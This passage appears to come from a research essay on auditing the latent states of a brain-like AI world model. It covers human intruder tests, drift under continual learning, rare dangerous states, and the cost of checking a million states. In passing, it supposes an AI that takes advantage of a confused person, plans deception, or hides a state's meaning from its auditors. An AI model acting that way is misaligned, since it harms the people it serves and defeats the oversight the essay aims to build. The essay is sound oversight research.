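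Context and time also matter more than in topic models, because LDA ignores word order, while a latent state can depend on what happened an hour ago. The same slammed door might activate one state after an argument and another on a windy day. Auditors could test for this by showing the model the same scene after different events. They would also need recordings of different lengths, because a state that lasts all afternoon looks constant in a ten-second clip. These suggestions follow from how predictive coding works, and nobody has tested them on a large world model.

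The meaning of a state can drift as the model learns. AXIOM's response to new colours is direct evidence that learned states change, and the studies of repeated training runs showed that topics and network features can differ from one run to the next. We don't know how quickly states would drift in a single AI that never stops learning. Auditors could regularly run a fixed set of recordings through the world model and retest a name whenever the state's activity on them changes. This would miss a state that responds to the old recordings as before but acquires another meaning in new situations.

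Some states may represent concepts that people have no word for. People can pass an intruder test without naming anything, so if they easily find the intruder for a state but no proposed name fits well, the state may need a longer description or a new term. If they can't find the intruder, the state might be noise or represent a concept they don't understand. Auditors could switch the state off, and if the model's predictions get worse, the state is probably not noise, though this doesn't reveal its meaning.

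Latent states also affect what an AI does. Two states could both be active whenever a person is confused, but one might lead the AI to explain things and the other to take advantage of the confusion. Both could get the name "person is confused" and pass every test that uses recordings. To tell them apart, auditors would have to change each state and see what the AI then plans to do.

Some evidence suggests that a name can fit a state's inputs without predicting its effects. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, for example, a sports topic led Gemma to write about the coronavirus. A world model could make such experiments safer, because auditors could inspect the imagined consequences before the AI acts. Heins and colleagues could already display AXIOM's imagined trajectories 32 steps ahead, but these showed coloured shapes moving rather than plans to deceive someone.

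Finally, studies of topics mostly report averages, while an auditor may be looking for a handful of dangerous states. Suppose a world model has a million states, ten of which are dangerous. If 99% of the states are named correctly, 10,000 are misnamed, and those could include all ten dangerous ones. A random check of 1,000 states would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. Random checks are good for estimating how reliable the names are overall, but finding rare states requires a targeted search, for example among states that strongly affect the AI's plans.

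### The cost of a million states

Nobody knows how many states a brain-like AGI would have, but Byrnes writes of millions of entries. If 15 people each spend 20 seconds on one intruder puzzle for each of a million states, the total is

1,000,000 × 15 × 20 seconds = 300 million seconds ≈ 83,000 hours

That is about 42 people working full-time for a year. At $15 an hour, it would cost $1.25 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

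The estimate is probably too low. It uses 15 people per puzzle, which is the number Hoyle and colleagues' 2021 simulations supported for ratings. For intrusion tests they recommended 25, which would take about 139,000 hours. Their goal was to compare whole models, and judging single states reliably may take more people. Twenty seconds per puzzle is also short, since watching five ten-second recordings takes 50. With 15 people and a minute per puzzle, the total would be 250,000 hours.

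With so many states, some would also pass by luck. If a state passes when at least 7 of 15 people find the intruder, about 1.8% of states without any recognisable pattern would pass. If half of the million states had no such pattern, about 9,000 of them would pass.

This time doesn't include testing the names. Having 15 people also apply each state's name to 20 new moments, at 10 seconds per moment, would add about 833,000 hours. If continual learning changed the meaning of 1% of the states every day, just repeating the 20-second puzzles for those states would keep about 100 people busy for eight hours a day. The AI would keep changing while they worked, unless its developers paused it.

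Language models could solve most of the puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to human judges on Paulo and Belrose's intruder test for network features, and current models are much more capable. But those puzzles used short texts. Also, a language model that names a state and then judges the name may repeat its own mistake. The AI under audit should not be the judge either, since it might have a reason to hide what a state means.

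People could then concentrate on the states that matter most. For 1% of the million states, the puzzles and the naming test together would take about 9,200 hours, or less than a year's work for five people. Choosing the right 1% would be difficult. Auditors could start with states that change the AI's plans when altered, but a dangerous state might only matter in situations the auditors never thought to try.
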